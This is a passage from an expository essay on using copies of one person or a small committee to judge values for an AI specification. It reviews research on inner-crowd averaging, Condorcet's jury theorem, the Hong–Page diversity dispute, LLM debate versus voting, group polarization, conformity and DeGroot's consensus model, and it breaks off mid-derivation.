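Nobody has copied a person, so the correlation of 0.8 is a guess. In the nearest experiments, people answer the same question twice and researchers average the two answers. In Vul and Pashler's *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), participants answered eight questions and then unexpectedly had to answer them again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, especially after the delay, but averaging the guesses of different people helped more.

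Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, compared the benefit of a second guess from the same person with that of a guess from someone else. They asked 101 students to date forty historical events and then to guess again. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Other students had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to guess again. Averaging their two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1 points. Averaging a student's first guess with that of another student, chosen at random, improved accuracy by 7.1 points.

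A plain second guess fell on the opposite side of the true date from the first only 7.9% of the time, which explains why it helped so little. The figure was 13.6% for a second guess made with the special instruction and 17.6% for another person's guess. Critics objected that people without the instruction often repeat their first answer, and that the instruction's advantage disappears on measures that account for this. If they are right, the instruction works mostly by getting people to give a different number, which a designer could do in other ways.

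The largest body of evidence comes from Holland Casino, a casino chain that ran a competition in three successive years. Visitors guessed how many small objects were in a container, for a prize of €100,000. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analyzed the 1.2 million guesses in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Ten guesses by one player were worth between 1.6 and 2 guesses by different players. They estimated that even an unlimited number of guesses by one player would be worth only about as much as one guess each from two people.

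They split each error (on a logarithmic scale) into a bias shared by all the players, a bias specific to the player, and noise that changed from guess to guess. Averaging one player's guesses removes only the noise. Averaging guesses from different players also removes the player-specific biases, which had about twice the variance of the noise. Neither removes the shared bias, which could be large. In 2015 the geometric mean of more than 400,000 guesses was 86% too high, and it beat only about half of the individual guesses.

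Waiting between guesses helped here too. The correlation between a player's two guesses was above 0.8 when they were entered together and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. But the players chose when to guess, so those who waited may have differed in other ways, and van Dolder and van den Assem mention a preregistered replication of the laboratory work that found no benefit from delay.

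Copies have an advantage over these players, who may remember their first guess and stay close to it when they guess again. A copy who separated from the others before the first guess has no earlier guess to remember. Copies could also live apart for centuries with different books, which might bring the correlation well below 0.5. But the further they drift, the more they resemble a committee whose members share a childhood, and the less reason we have to expect them to still want the same things.

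### A parliament of Anns

Designers can also try to make the copies differ. One way is to set up a moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views decide what to do by debate, voting or bargaining. One copy of Ann might speak for utilitarianism, which judges actions by how much well-being they produce, and another for the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. A third might speak for the wish for a quiet life that Ann risked forgetting once she had abolished tiredness.

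Ann already has the desire that this last delegate defends. She could defend it herself, but on a busy morning she doesn't bother, and giving the job to a copy ensures that somebody does. Assigning roles can therefore recover whatever Ann knows and isn't using. Herzog and Hertwig saw something similar when they asked people to forecast the 2007 Swiss election twice, once from their own point of view and once from that of someone unlike them. The average of the two forecasts was again more accurate.

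Roles can't recover anything that Ann has never come across or can't take seriously. The copy who plays a utilitarian plays Ann's idea of one. Ann also decides which views get a delegate, so if it never occurs to her that insects matter, nobody will speak for them. And a delegate who doesn't believe her own case may give in where a real believer would have found a better reply. She might come to believe it after arguing it for a century. The parliament would then have a real advocate, but it would be harder to claim that the result was faithful to the original Ann.

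Even when roles make the copies less alike, they can make each copy less accurate, because a copy who argues for a view she doubts will often judge worse than one who says what she thinks. As an invented example, suppose that roles lower the correlation between the copies' errors from 0.8 to 0.6 but raise each copy's error variance from 1 to 1.2. The error variance of a hundred copies' average judgment then falls from 0.802 to 0.725. If each copy's variance rises to 1.4 instead, the figure for the average is 0.846, which is worse than without roles. It seems safer to let the copies argue in character and then have them drop the roles before they give their final judgments.

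Another difficulty Carlsmith raises is that somebody has to choose the parliament's rules. He imagines a person whose choice would depend on the weather or on what the person ate for breakfast. Different copies of Ann might well set up different parliaments.

### Identical language models that debate or vote

Language models are the only kind of deliberator that researchers can copy today. Several runs of one model share everything the model has learned, and their answers differ only because the model's word choice is partly random. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares a team of identical models to one person who guesses repeatedly.

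In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tried to separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of letting them talk. They gave questions from seven benchmarks to five runs of one small model. The runs voted either immediately or after up to five rounds of reading each other's answers and revising their own. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single run averaged 72.1%, voting without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. On arithmetic, a single run scored 81%, voting without discussion 99%, and five rounds of open debate 67%. A second model, Llama3.1-8B, gave the same ranking on average, and a larger Qwen model gained no more from debate than from voting on the two tasks they tested.

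Their explanation uses a model related to the Pólya urn. Each agent starts with weights on the possible answers and picks one at random in proportion to those weights. It then sees what the others picked and adds one to the weight of each answer for every agent that gave it. Debate may make an unsure agent very confident, but it doesn't change the agent's expected belief in the correct answer. To test what was missing, Choi and colleagues ran an artificial version in which any agent that found the correct answer had to keep it. Accuracy then rose as high as 84%. So debate can help a great deal if the members can recognize a correct answer.

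Other experiments with identical models support the same conclusion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three copies of one model deliberated to a consensus that was no more accurate than the pooled estimates they had made alone. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), extra randomness made the agents' first answers more varied, but by the third round of debate they agreed almost as much as they did without it. Debating agents scored 61.7% on one set of hard questions and 59.3% on another, while agents that only revised their own work scored 60.0% and 60.7% using about a third as much text.

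Assigned roles have a mixed record. Choi and colleagues assigned their agents roles such as mathematician, lawyer and economist. This did not improve voting accuracy on school mathematics, but on medical questions voting accuracy rose from 79.4% to 82.4%, and the best debate reached 84.2%. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes a failed attempt to make voters' errors less alike by giving each voter a different strategy for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or trying small cases.

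Research on different models bears on how well copies of one person could check each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more, as did more accurate models. Using one model's answers to grade the others overrated weaker models, because mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. It also underrated models better than the grading model, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grading model was mistaken. A supervising Ann risks both problems. She will accept mistakes she shares with an explorer, and she may reject an explorer whose judgment has become better than hers.

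It is hard to say how much of this carries over to human copies. Choi's agents were small models that answered short questions in a few rounds, and they had no separate lives in which to diverge. In the urn model, agents also count the answers they hear without judging the reasons behind them. Ann can follow a proof, so one copy who finds it can convince ninety-nine who were wrong. That should make discussion among human copies more useful in mathematics than these results suggest. It is less clear that discussion would help on a question of value, where an argument can sound right to every copy because each would have made it herself. A specification that uses copies should at least record what each one thinks before they talk, because afterwards nobody can tell whether they agree independently or have persuaded each other.

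## Specifying a small committee of different people

Ann's copies can't tell her that she has been wrong about insects all her life, because they all share her view. The designers could add someone who could tell her this, such as Ben, who studies bees and believes that they feel pain. But they would then have to record a second brain, the AI would have to predict a second mind, and Ann may come to dislike Ben. Whether to include him depends on what the designers want the difference between him and Ann to achieve.

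### What Ben adds

The first benefit is that Ben's errors overlap less with Ann's than a copy's would, which is why two people did better than a hundred copies. This doesn't require the members to speak to each other, or some members to be better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), diversity concerns where people's judgments come from, and two members can be right equally often for different reasons.

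Ben also knows things that Ann doesn't, and this difference favors a group much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five people has a 30% chance of noticing the fact that settles a question, and that anyone who misses it answers wrongly. If they vote without talking, at least three of them must notice it, which happens 16% of the time. If they talk first, and anyone who noticed the fact can make the others see it, they fail only when all five miss it, so they succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$. The group therefore does about half as well as a single member when it votes silently, and nearly three times as well when it talks first. As with the debating language models, this improvement depends on the members recognizing the decisive point when someone else makes it.

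Finally, Ben will object, and Ann doesn't control when he stops. He can help even if he is wrong. If bees turn out to feel nothing, Ann still has to work out why, and she may discover that her reason for ignoring beetles was no better than his reason for worrying about bees.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 when a silent vote helps. His theorem assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Each member votes for the correct option with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half, and the votes are statistically independent. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of members $n$ and approaches 1. The probability itself is

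$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If five members are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability $0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$, where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five of them are right. If each is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.317, so voting makes the group less likely to be right than a single member, as it did with Ann's copies.

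Members' votes may not be independent even if they vote in secret and have never met, because they may have read the same misleading book. One can try to repair the theorem by assuming only that votes are independent given such common influences. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this makes it harder to believe the theorem's other assumption, that each member is more likely to be right than wrong, because on some questions the common influences mislead most people.

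Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of questions are easy, so that each member is right with probability 0.8, and 30% are misleading, so that each is right with probability 0.2. One member is right 62% of the time. A majority of five such members would be right 72% of the time if their errors were independent, but it is right only 68% of the time because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. A majority of a million members would be right 70% of the time, since it would get every easy question right and every misleading one wrong. Adding members can't overcome the limits of the evidence they share. A committee needs different evidence to do better, which is a reason to choose people who learned what they know in different places.

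The theorem also assumes that members are equally good, and the designers may have picked Ann because she is better than everyone else. If Ann is right with probability 0.8 and votes with two colleagues who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right only 74% of the time. She would need twelve such colleagues before a majority vote became more reliable than she is alone. Giving better members heavier votes avoids this loss. With four colleagues, the best possible weights let Ann prevail unless all four oppose her, and the group is right 80.5% of the time. This improves on Ann alone by about half a percentage point, but the designers must specify four more people and know how good each member is.

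### If there is no correct answer

Like the error formula for copies, the jury theorems apply only if one answer is correct regardless of who votes or how. Neither the formula nor the theorems apply if an outcome is good *because* this committee would choose it.

Moral realism, the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anybody thinks, would give the committee's vote a fact to track, but a weaker view is enough. If a society constructs morality, the vote can still track it, provided the society constructed it before the committee met.

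Someone who rejects both can fall back on faithfulness, as with the copies, and say that each member has their own correct answer. The group's correct answer is then the one that is correct for most members. Suppose that three of the five would ideally favor equal weight for people a thousand years from now, that the other two would ideally favor half weight, and that each votes for their own ideal conclusion with probability 0.6. The majority will favor equal weight with probability 0.54, compared with 0.683 if all five had the same ideal answer. Voting still helps a little, but only to find out what most of these five people would ideally conclude. If the designers replace one of the three with someone who would ideally favor half weight, the correct answer changes.

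Much of the deliberator's work avoids this problem because it isn't about ultimate values. Suppose Ann discounts the future at a constant rate that halves the weight of people a thousand years away. She may not have noticed that people ten thousand years away then count for less than a thousandth as much as people now. Ben can prove this to her with arithmetic, although whether it is acceptable remains a moral question.

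### Does diversity trump ability?

Condorcet's members each vote once, whereas Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied members who build on each other's work. Each solver searches for a better solution until it gets stuck, and then another carries on from there. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example of this process. Two of the solvers in that example are called Ann and Ben here.

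| Starting solution | Value | Where Ann gets to | Where Ben gets to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a |
| b | 1/2 | b | c |
| c | 3/4 | d | c |
| d | 1 | d | d |

Ann reaches an average value of 0.75 over the four starting points and Ben reaches 0.69, so Ann is the better solver. But she gets stuck at b, and a hundred copies of her would get stuck there too. Ben can move from b to c, and Ann can move from c to d, so together they always find the best solution.

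Hong and Page tested the idea by simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver is a list of three numbers, such as (1, 4, 11). It looks that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps helps. With steps of up to 12 places, a group of the ten best solvers reached 92.6 on average and a group of ten random ones reached 94.5. With steps of up to 20, the figures were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers were similar, so they got stuck in the same places.

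The random groups got this result with members who were only slightly less able than the best solvers. In a typical run, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. A designer who replaces an excellent philosopher with a random person probably gives up more ability than that.

Hong and Page also proved that, for suitable group and pool sizes, a random group of solvers outperforms the best members of a much larger random pool. They assumed that no solver ever makes a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best solution, that some solver can improve any solution short of the best, and that there is a single best solver.

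In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It fails if two solutions can have the same value, because solvers may then switch between them without finding a better one. To show that the corrected version is trivial, she used six solvers numbered like the faces of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick each solver at least once, and all six together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will include more than fifty copies of the best solver, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all the solvers, including the best one, with the best one alone.

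She thought this made the theorem useless for hiring, since nobody can employ fifty copies of an applicant. The designers of a formal value specification can use fifty copies of one person, but for them the problem is the theorem's assumption that extra copies add nothing. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm set to paint a house would paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten humans probably wouldn't. Ann's copies would presumably start by dividing up the walls.

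In a reply printed in full in The College Fix's *Mathematicians refute oft-cited ‘diversity trumps ability’ study*, Page conceded that he and Hong had left out the assumption about equal values, but dismissed ties as having probability zero. He defended the theorem as an extreme case, arguing that if a random group always wins under strict conditions, it probably wins often under looser ones, and the simulations seemed to confirm this. He also wrote that ability can beat diversity in the same model. Hong and Page had already noted in 2004 that the best solvers are identical only because the model uses a finite set of solutions, and that in a more general version the best solvers are merely similar.

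Thompson also objected to the simulation. She built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she credited the result to randomness rather than diversity. Daniel Kuehn rejects most of her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), but he thought her discussion of randomness was valuable. Singer defends the original reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* and says the dispute shows that better measures of diversity are needed. Hong and Page's score looks crude because it compares lists place by place, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though they contain the same steps.

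Later work has not shown the simulation to be a reliable guide for choosing people. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicates Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. Romaniega proved an opposite theorem by assuming that members can disagree and that the diverse group is slightly less able. He doesn't claim that his theorem has any social content either, but uses it to show that the choice of assumptions determines which group does better.

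The theorem assumes that all the solvers rank the solutions the same way. This assumption matters most for a committee on values, though Thompson's critics and defenders mostly do not address it. Ben can move the group from b to c only because Ann agrees that c is better. If she thought c was worse, she would take the group straight back to b. The theorem therefore supports a mixed committee for problems whose solutions everyone can recognize, but gives little support where the members disagree about what counts as a solution.

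### Where groups beat individuals

Experiments on reasoning fit this division. In the Wason selection task, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. They might show E, K, 4 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E and 4. The right choice is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and no letter behind the 4 could.

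In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), Moshman and Geil gave students a difficult version of the puzzle. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. At that individual rate, a group of that size has roughly a 40% chance of including someone who can solve it alone, so the groups did more than copy their best member's answer. Moshman and Geil concluded that members built the solution together, each contributing part of the argument.

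A confident member might still have pushed the others into agreeing. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave people working alone an argument against their own answer, without indicating how confident its author was. Many switched to the correct answer, and hardly anyone switched to an incorrect one. In groups, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when somebody else was more confident. Many participants then solved new, similar problems alone, which suggests they had understood the argument.

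Anyone can check the answers to these puzzles after hearing the explanation, but there is no comparable way to check whether insects matter morally. Researchers can show that discussion changes people's moral judgments, but without an agreed answer they can't show that the changes are improvements. Groups may still do well on the parts of a moral question that can be checked, such as whether an argument is valid or a view is consistent. On the other parts, the same habit of yielding to good arguments leaves them open to persuasive bad ones, and discussion brings other pressures as well.

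### Choosing members and size

Each member still needs the qualities that made Ann a good candidate, which are steadiness on hard cases, patience and little desire to be obeyed. Among people who have them, the designers should choose members by what they add to the group instead of ranking them separately. Suppose, with invented scores, that Ann gets 80 of 100 test questions right. Ben gets 78, including 4 of the 20 that Ann missed, and Chloe gets 70, including 15 of those 20. At least one member of the pair gets 84 questions right if Ann works with Ben, and 95 if she works with Chloe. Chloe is therefore the better colleague for Ann, as long as Ann can tell when Chloe is right.

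How much ability the designers should give up for diversity depends on the committee's task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* reports that earlier studies found diversity more important for estimating quantities, and ability more important for hard technical problems. A committee that has to do decision theory shouldn't include people who can't follow it. Moral questions have no agreed answers to test candidates against, but the designers can see how differently candidates think by giving them all the same draft argument and comparing their objections. Differences in age, nationality or religion are at best a rough guide to differences in thinking. Hong and Page distinguished such differences from differences in how people tackle problems, and warned that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. People chosen because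 they think differently also needn't represent any larger group.

Designers might also select for social skill. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. This general ability was only weakly related to the members' average or highest intelligence. It also correlated with members' skill at reading other people's emotions, more equal turn-taking in conversation and a larger share of women.

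Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, got a very different result from three studies with 312 people. The members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and neither turn-taking nor the share of women had the predicted effect. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalyzed several data sets and doubted that there was much of a general factor. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people and again found the factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than the members' skills did. Because the evidence is so divided, it would be rash to choose a weaker thinker for their pleasant manner, but it is sensible to choose the better listener when two candidates are otherwise equally good.

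The gains from adding members shrink quickly. If members are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648 with three members, 0.683 with five, 0.710 with seven and 0.733 with nine. Shared error reduces the gains further. At the invented correlation of 0.3 used for different people above, five members are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges and nine to 2.6. Going from five members to nine also raises the number of pairs who have to get along from 10 to 36. Members of a large body may put in less effort, and *The more the merrier?* found that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems whose answers are hard to demonstrate. A committee of three, five or seven is therefore defensible.

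### When a member is not who the designers meant

So far the committee has consisted of the people the designers chose. But the recipe for a brain model might return a program that imitates Ben's typing and not his judgment, or the search in Leake's proposal might settle on the wrong file. Suppose each member has a 0.9 chance of being specified correctly, independently of the others. The chance that all five are correct is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The chance that at least three are correct is

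$$10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + (0.9)^5 = 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991.$$

| Members | All correct | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.991 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.997 |

The decision rule determines which column applies, and therefore whether five people are safer than one. If the output needs everyone's consent, one faulty member can block it by never consenting, and the committee is less reliable than Ann alone. It is also less reliable than Ann alone if the members work in a chain and each accepts the previous member's notes without checking them.

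Averaging grades falls in between. Suppose four sound members give an outcome 0.60, 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68, and a faulty fifth gives it 0. The average drops to 0.51, while the median, the middle grade, is 0.62. As long as a majority of members are sound, the median stays within the range of their grades.

Even with a sound majority, which has probability 0.991, the committee can give a wrong answer. If sound members are right with probability 0.6 and faulty ones are always wrong, each member is right with probability 0.54, and a majority of five is right with probability 0.57. When two members are faulty, the three sound ones must all agree to outvote them. A faulty member may also mislead the others during discussion before the vote.

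The calculation depends just as heavily on the faults being independent. If each member's chance of a fault stays at 0.1, but half of that risk comes from a flaw in the method that would affect every member, the chance of a sound majority falls from 0.991 to 0.949. If all of the risk comes from such a flaw, either all five members are correct or none is, and the chance is 0.9, the same as for one person. Designers can make some of the risks independent by having different teams record the members with different equipment. This is harder to do for the mathematics, since the same few lines would probably pick out all five people, and a mistake in those lines would spoil a committee of any size.

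## How group discussion distorts judgment: polarization, conformity and domination

Even if every member of a committee is exactly the person the designers intended, discussion can make the members worse judges. It spreads facts and proofs to members who lack them, but it also spreads mistakes and gives more weight to the opinions of the members who are hardest to interrupt.

### Five people who mildly agree

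Suppose Ann, Ben, Chloe and two colleagues all lean slightly toward giving people in the far future less weight than people now living. Psychologists have often found that after discussion, a group like this leans further in the same direction than its members did on average beforehand, a tendency they call group polarization. The name is misleading, because the members typically move in the same direction and end up closer together rather than splitting into camps.

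The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and his collaborators attribute much of this to a skewed pool of arguments. In an invented example, each of the five knows two arguments for discounting the future and one against. The ten arguments in favor are all different, but everyone knows the same argument against. Once they have shared their arguments, each knows ten in favor and one against, and all five favor discounting more strongly, without anybody lying or trying to please the others.

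They also compare themselves with each other. Ann likes to think she is a little more hard-headed about the future than most people. When she finds that everyone in the room is as hard-headed as she is, she takes a more hard-headed position to stay ahead of them, and the others do the same. Growing confidence adds to the effect. People often hedge because they don't know whether anyone agrees with them, and they stop once they see that their colleagues do.

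The pool of arguments can become more skewed as discussion continues. Sunstein (2000) quotes a passage about members who grow reluctant to mention information that might contradict the emerging consensus. In the invented example, that information would be the only argument against discounting.

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment on group polarization with 63 citizens of Colorado. People from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, met in separate groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart, while disagreement within the groups shrank. The opinions people gave anonymously also shifted, which suggests that they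 weren't just conforming in public.

Although copies of Ann are as like-minded as a group can be, pooling arguments doesn't polarize them at the start, because they all know the same ones. If each copy knows two arguments for a view and one against, sharing them leaves that balance unchanged. The danger is that the copies become too confident, since each hears her own opinion repeated by people who sound sensible to her.

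### Boulder and Dallas

An experiment called America in One Room seemed to produce the opposite result. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing 47 policy proposals in groups of about thirteen (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). They rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after. Republicans and Democrats started out deeply divided on 26 of the proposals. The parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of those 26, and Fishkin and colleagues report that the change was statistically significant in 19 cases. A control group of 844 people, who answered the same questions without deliberating, hardly changed their ratings.

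Some changes were large. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. People who started at either end of the scale, 0 or 10, moved toward the middle on all 26 proposals. They had almost no other way to move, but the same was true of the control group, and the difference between the two groups was still significant on every proposal.

The two experiments differed in several ways at once. The Colorado groups consisted of people who already agreed, whereas the organizers in Dallas assigned voters to groups at random. The Dallas voters had briefing materials that people with opposing views had checked for balance, and they could question panels of competing experts. Trained moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing their own views. Nobody asked the groups for a joint decision, and everyone gave their final ratings in confidence.

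We can't say which of these differences mattered most, because no one changed them one at a time. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, so the briefing papers alone probably didn't cause the changes. They explain the changes by saying that partisans had formed their views from one-sided arguments and moved when they met the other side's. If they are right, the parties should move less where they start out less divided, and they came significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals.

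The two teams' results also conflict less than they seem to, because the teams measured different things. On a proposal to rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, the Democrats' average rose from 7.16 to 8.56 and the Republicans' from 4.24 to 6.15. Fishkin and colleagues count this as depolarization, since both parties ended up on the same side. But with the parties weighted equally, the combined average rose from 5.7 to 7.4, further in the direction it already leaned. On a proposal to give every newborn child a government bond, the combined average fell from 4.75 to 2.43 while the gap between the parties nearly halved. So factions can move closer together while the group as a whole polarizes. That shift matters for an AI that acts on a committee's conclusion, and the members' agreement does little to offset it.

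Mixed membership is the easiest precaution for designers to copy, but they can only ensure disagreement on questions they have thought of. Five philosophers chosen because they disagree about future generations may all share a taste for neat theories. Discussion would then probably strengthen that taste, as it strengthened the shared views of the like-minded groups in Boulder.

The wider literature doesn't settle how often groups polarize. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eighty papers, which split roughly evenly between those reporting more polarization after deliberation and those reporting less.

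### When a group should move

Moderation is not always the best outcome of deliberation, though Lindell notes that people normally regard it as desirable. A group that began mildly opposed to slavery and ended up strongly opposed would count as polarized, and few people would want it to go back. Someone who has never thought about a question will often start near the middle by default, and thinking about it properly will take them somewhere else.

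Probability theory gives a cleaner version of this reply. Suppose that each of the five members has seen evidence that favors some claim by odds of two to one, starting from even odds, so that each is 67% sure. If the five pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply:

$$2^5 : 1 = 32 : 1,$$

and after sharing what they know, all five should be 97% sure. They have polarized, and they were right to. But if all five got their evidence from the same book, they should stay at 67%, and a group that reaches 97% has counted one book five times. The shift looks identical from outside. Whether it is justified depends on how much of the members' evidence overlaps, so designers should be more suspicious of a big shift among Ann's copies than of the same shift in a mixed committee.

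In field studies, discussion sometimes persuades people in ways that the standard account of polarization would not predict. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2021) studied people seated at random in small groups to discuss American fiscal policy, and their changes in opinion did not fit the supposed law that small groups polarize. An earlier paper from the same project, *Ideology, Deliberation and Persuasion within Small Groups* (2013), reported that informative discussion was most closely tied to persuasion when liberals came to agree with conservative policies or conservatives with liberal ones. A desire to fit in with their own side would not explain those shifts.

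Goyal and colleagues looked at whether people changed places. If everybody moves two points toward an extreme, or halves their distance from the average, the person who was keenest on a proposal beforehand is still the keenest afterwards. To measure this, take every pair of participants and compare their order before and after. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

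which equals 1 if nobody overtakes anybody. In two online deliberations across 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 people, $\tau$ was lower among those who deliberated than in the control groups on 97% and 93% of the questions. Whatever happened in those discussions, it wasn't everyone drifting in step. Random wavering would also lower $\tau$, though, and the control groups only reveal how much people waver when nobody has stirred up the subject.

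For a third event, with 617 people in 116 groups, they used a language model to code 6,232 statements. Groups moved toward the positions their members had spoken in favor of, and even people who had said nothing on the topic tended to move. The link between what members said and how the group moved was stronger in groups that gave more reasons. New information made no comparable difference. This is hard to reconcile with the skewed-pool explanation, which implies that new arguments should move people most. The study is observational, and its coding counted anecdotes as reasons, although an anecdote can persuade people without being much of an argument.

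### Who speaks first

Conformity is giving or adopting an answer because others have given it. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was working for Asch and sometimes gave the same wrong answer. The real participants went along with them about a third of the time. They went along much less often if even one other person gave the right answer.

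Going along with others can be quite sensible, and that makes it harder to prevent. Suppose the members of a committee speak in turn on a yes-or-no question, and each is privately right with probability 0.6. A member says what she thinks unless one answer is already ahead by two, in which case she joins it, since two people as good as she is outweigh her own opinion. Whoever is ahead by two has then won, because everyone who follows will join them. The chance that the winner is the right answer is

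$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69.$$

If 101 people speak in turn under this rule, the group is right 69% of the time, compared with about 98% if they vote without hearing each other. For a committee of five, speaking in turn lowers accuracy only slightly, from 68.3% to 67.1%.

Small committees have a different problem, because their members can no longer tell how reliable their agreement is. When five people speak in turn, they all give the same answer more than half the time, and those unanimous answers are right 69% of the time. Five people who vote in secret rarely all agree, but when they do, they are right 88% of the time. A committee that speaks in turn but treats its unanimity as if it came from a secret vote will settle questions it should have left open.

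The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) that early accidents can have large effects on which songs become popular. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The popular songs became more popular than they did without the counts, and different songs came first in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts came first in one world and 40th in another.

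Quality still had some effect, since the best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but nearly anything could happen to the songs in between. This is the Pólya urn again, with downloads in place of balls. The conclusions of a long deliberation may be like the middling songs, each defensible and none clearly the best. The role of chance was visible only because the experiment had eight separate worlds. A designer with one committee can't see how much of its answer is due to chance. Running several separate groups could show this, but the designer would then have to decide how to combine their answers.

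Juries show a similar effect on a smaller scale. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 six-person mock juries drawn from over 3,000 citizens. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median award their members had favored before deliberating. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Deliberation also made the awards more erratic.

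Money is awkward to deliberate about because it has no natural ceiling. A grade between 0 and 1 has a ceiling, but a committee writing a specification that returns such a grade will still spend much of its time on quantities without one, such as how many beetles matter as much as one human. If it is rhetorically easier to argue for adding a zero than against it, the members' initial balance of opinion won't protect them from drifting upward.

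### How one member can prevail

Domination is a state in which one member's views largely determine the group's conclusion. It doesn't require bullying. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model in 1974 that shows how it can come about among people who all listen politely. Each member holds an opinion that one can write as a number, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of everyone's opinions:

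$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t),$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight that member $i$ gives to member $j$, and each member's weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ann leads a committee of three. She gives her own opinion a weight of 0.8 and Ben's and Chloe's 0.1 each. Ben and Chloe each give Ann's opinion 0.5, their own 0.25 and each other's 0.25. To track Ann's influence, we start her opinion at 1 and theirs at 0.

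| Round | Ann | Ben and Chloe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.722 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.717 | 0.709 |

They are heading for 0.714, so Ann's starting view makes up 71% of the consensus. One can find this figure without running the rounds. Let $s$ be Ann's share of the final consensus. Holding one extra round first can't change where the group ends up, so $s$ has to satisfy

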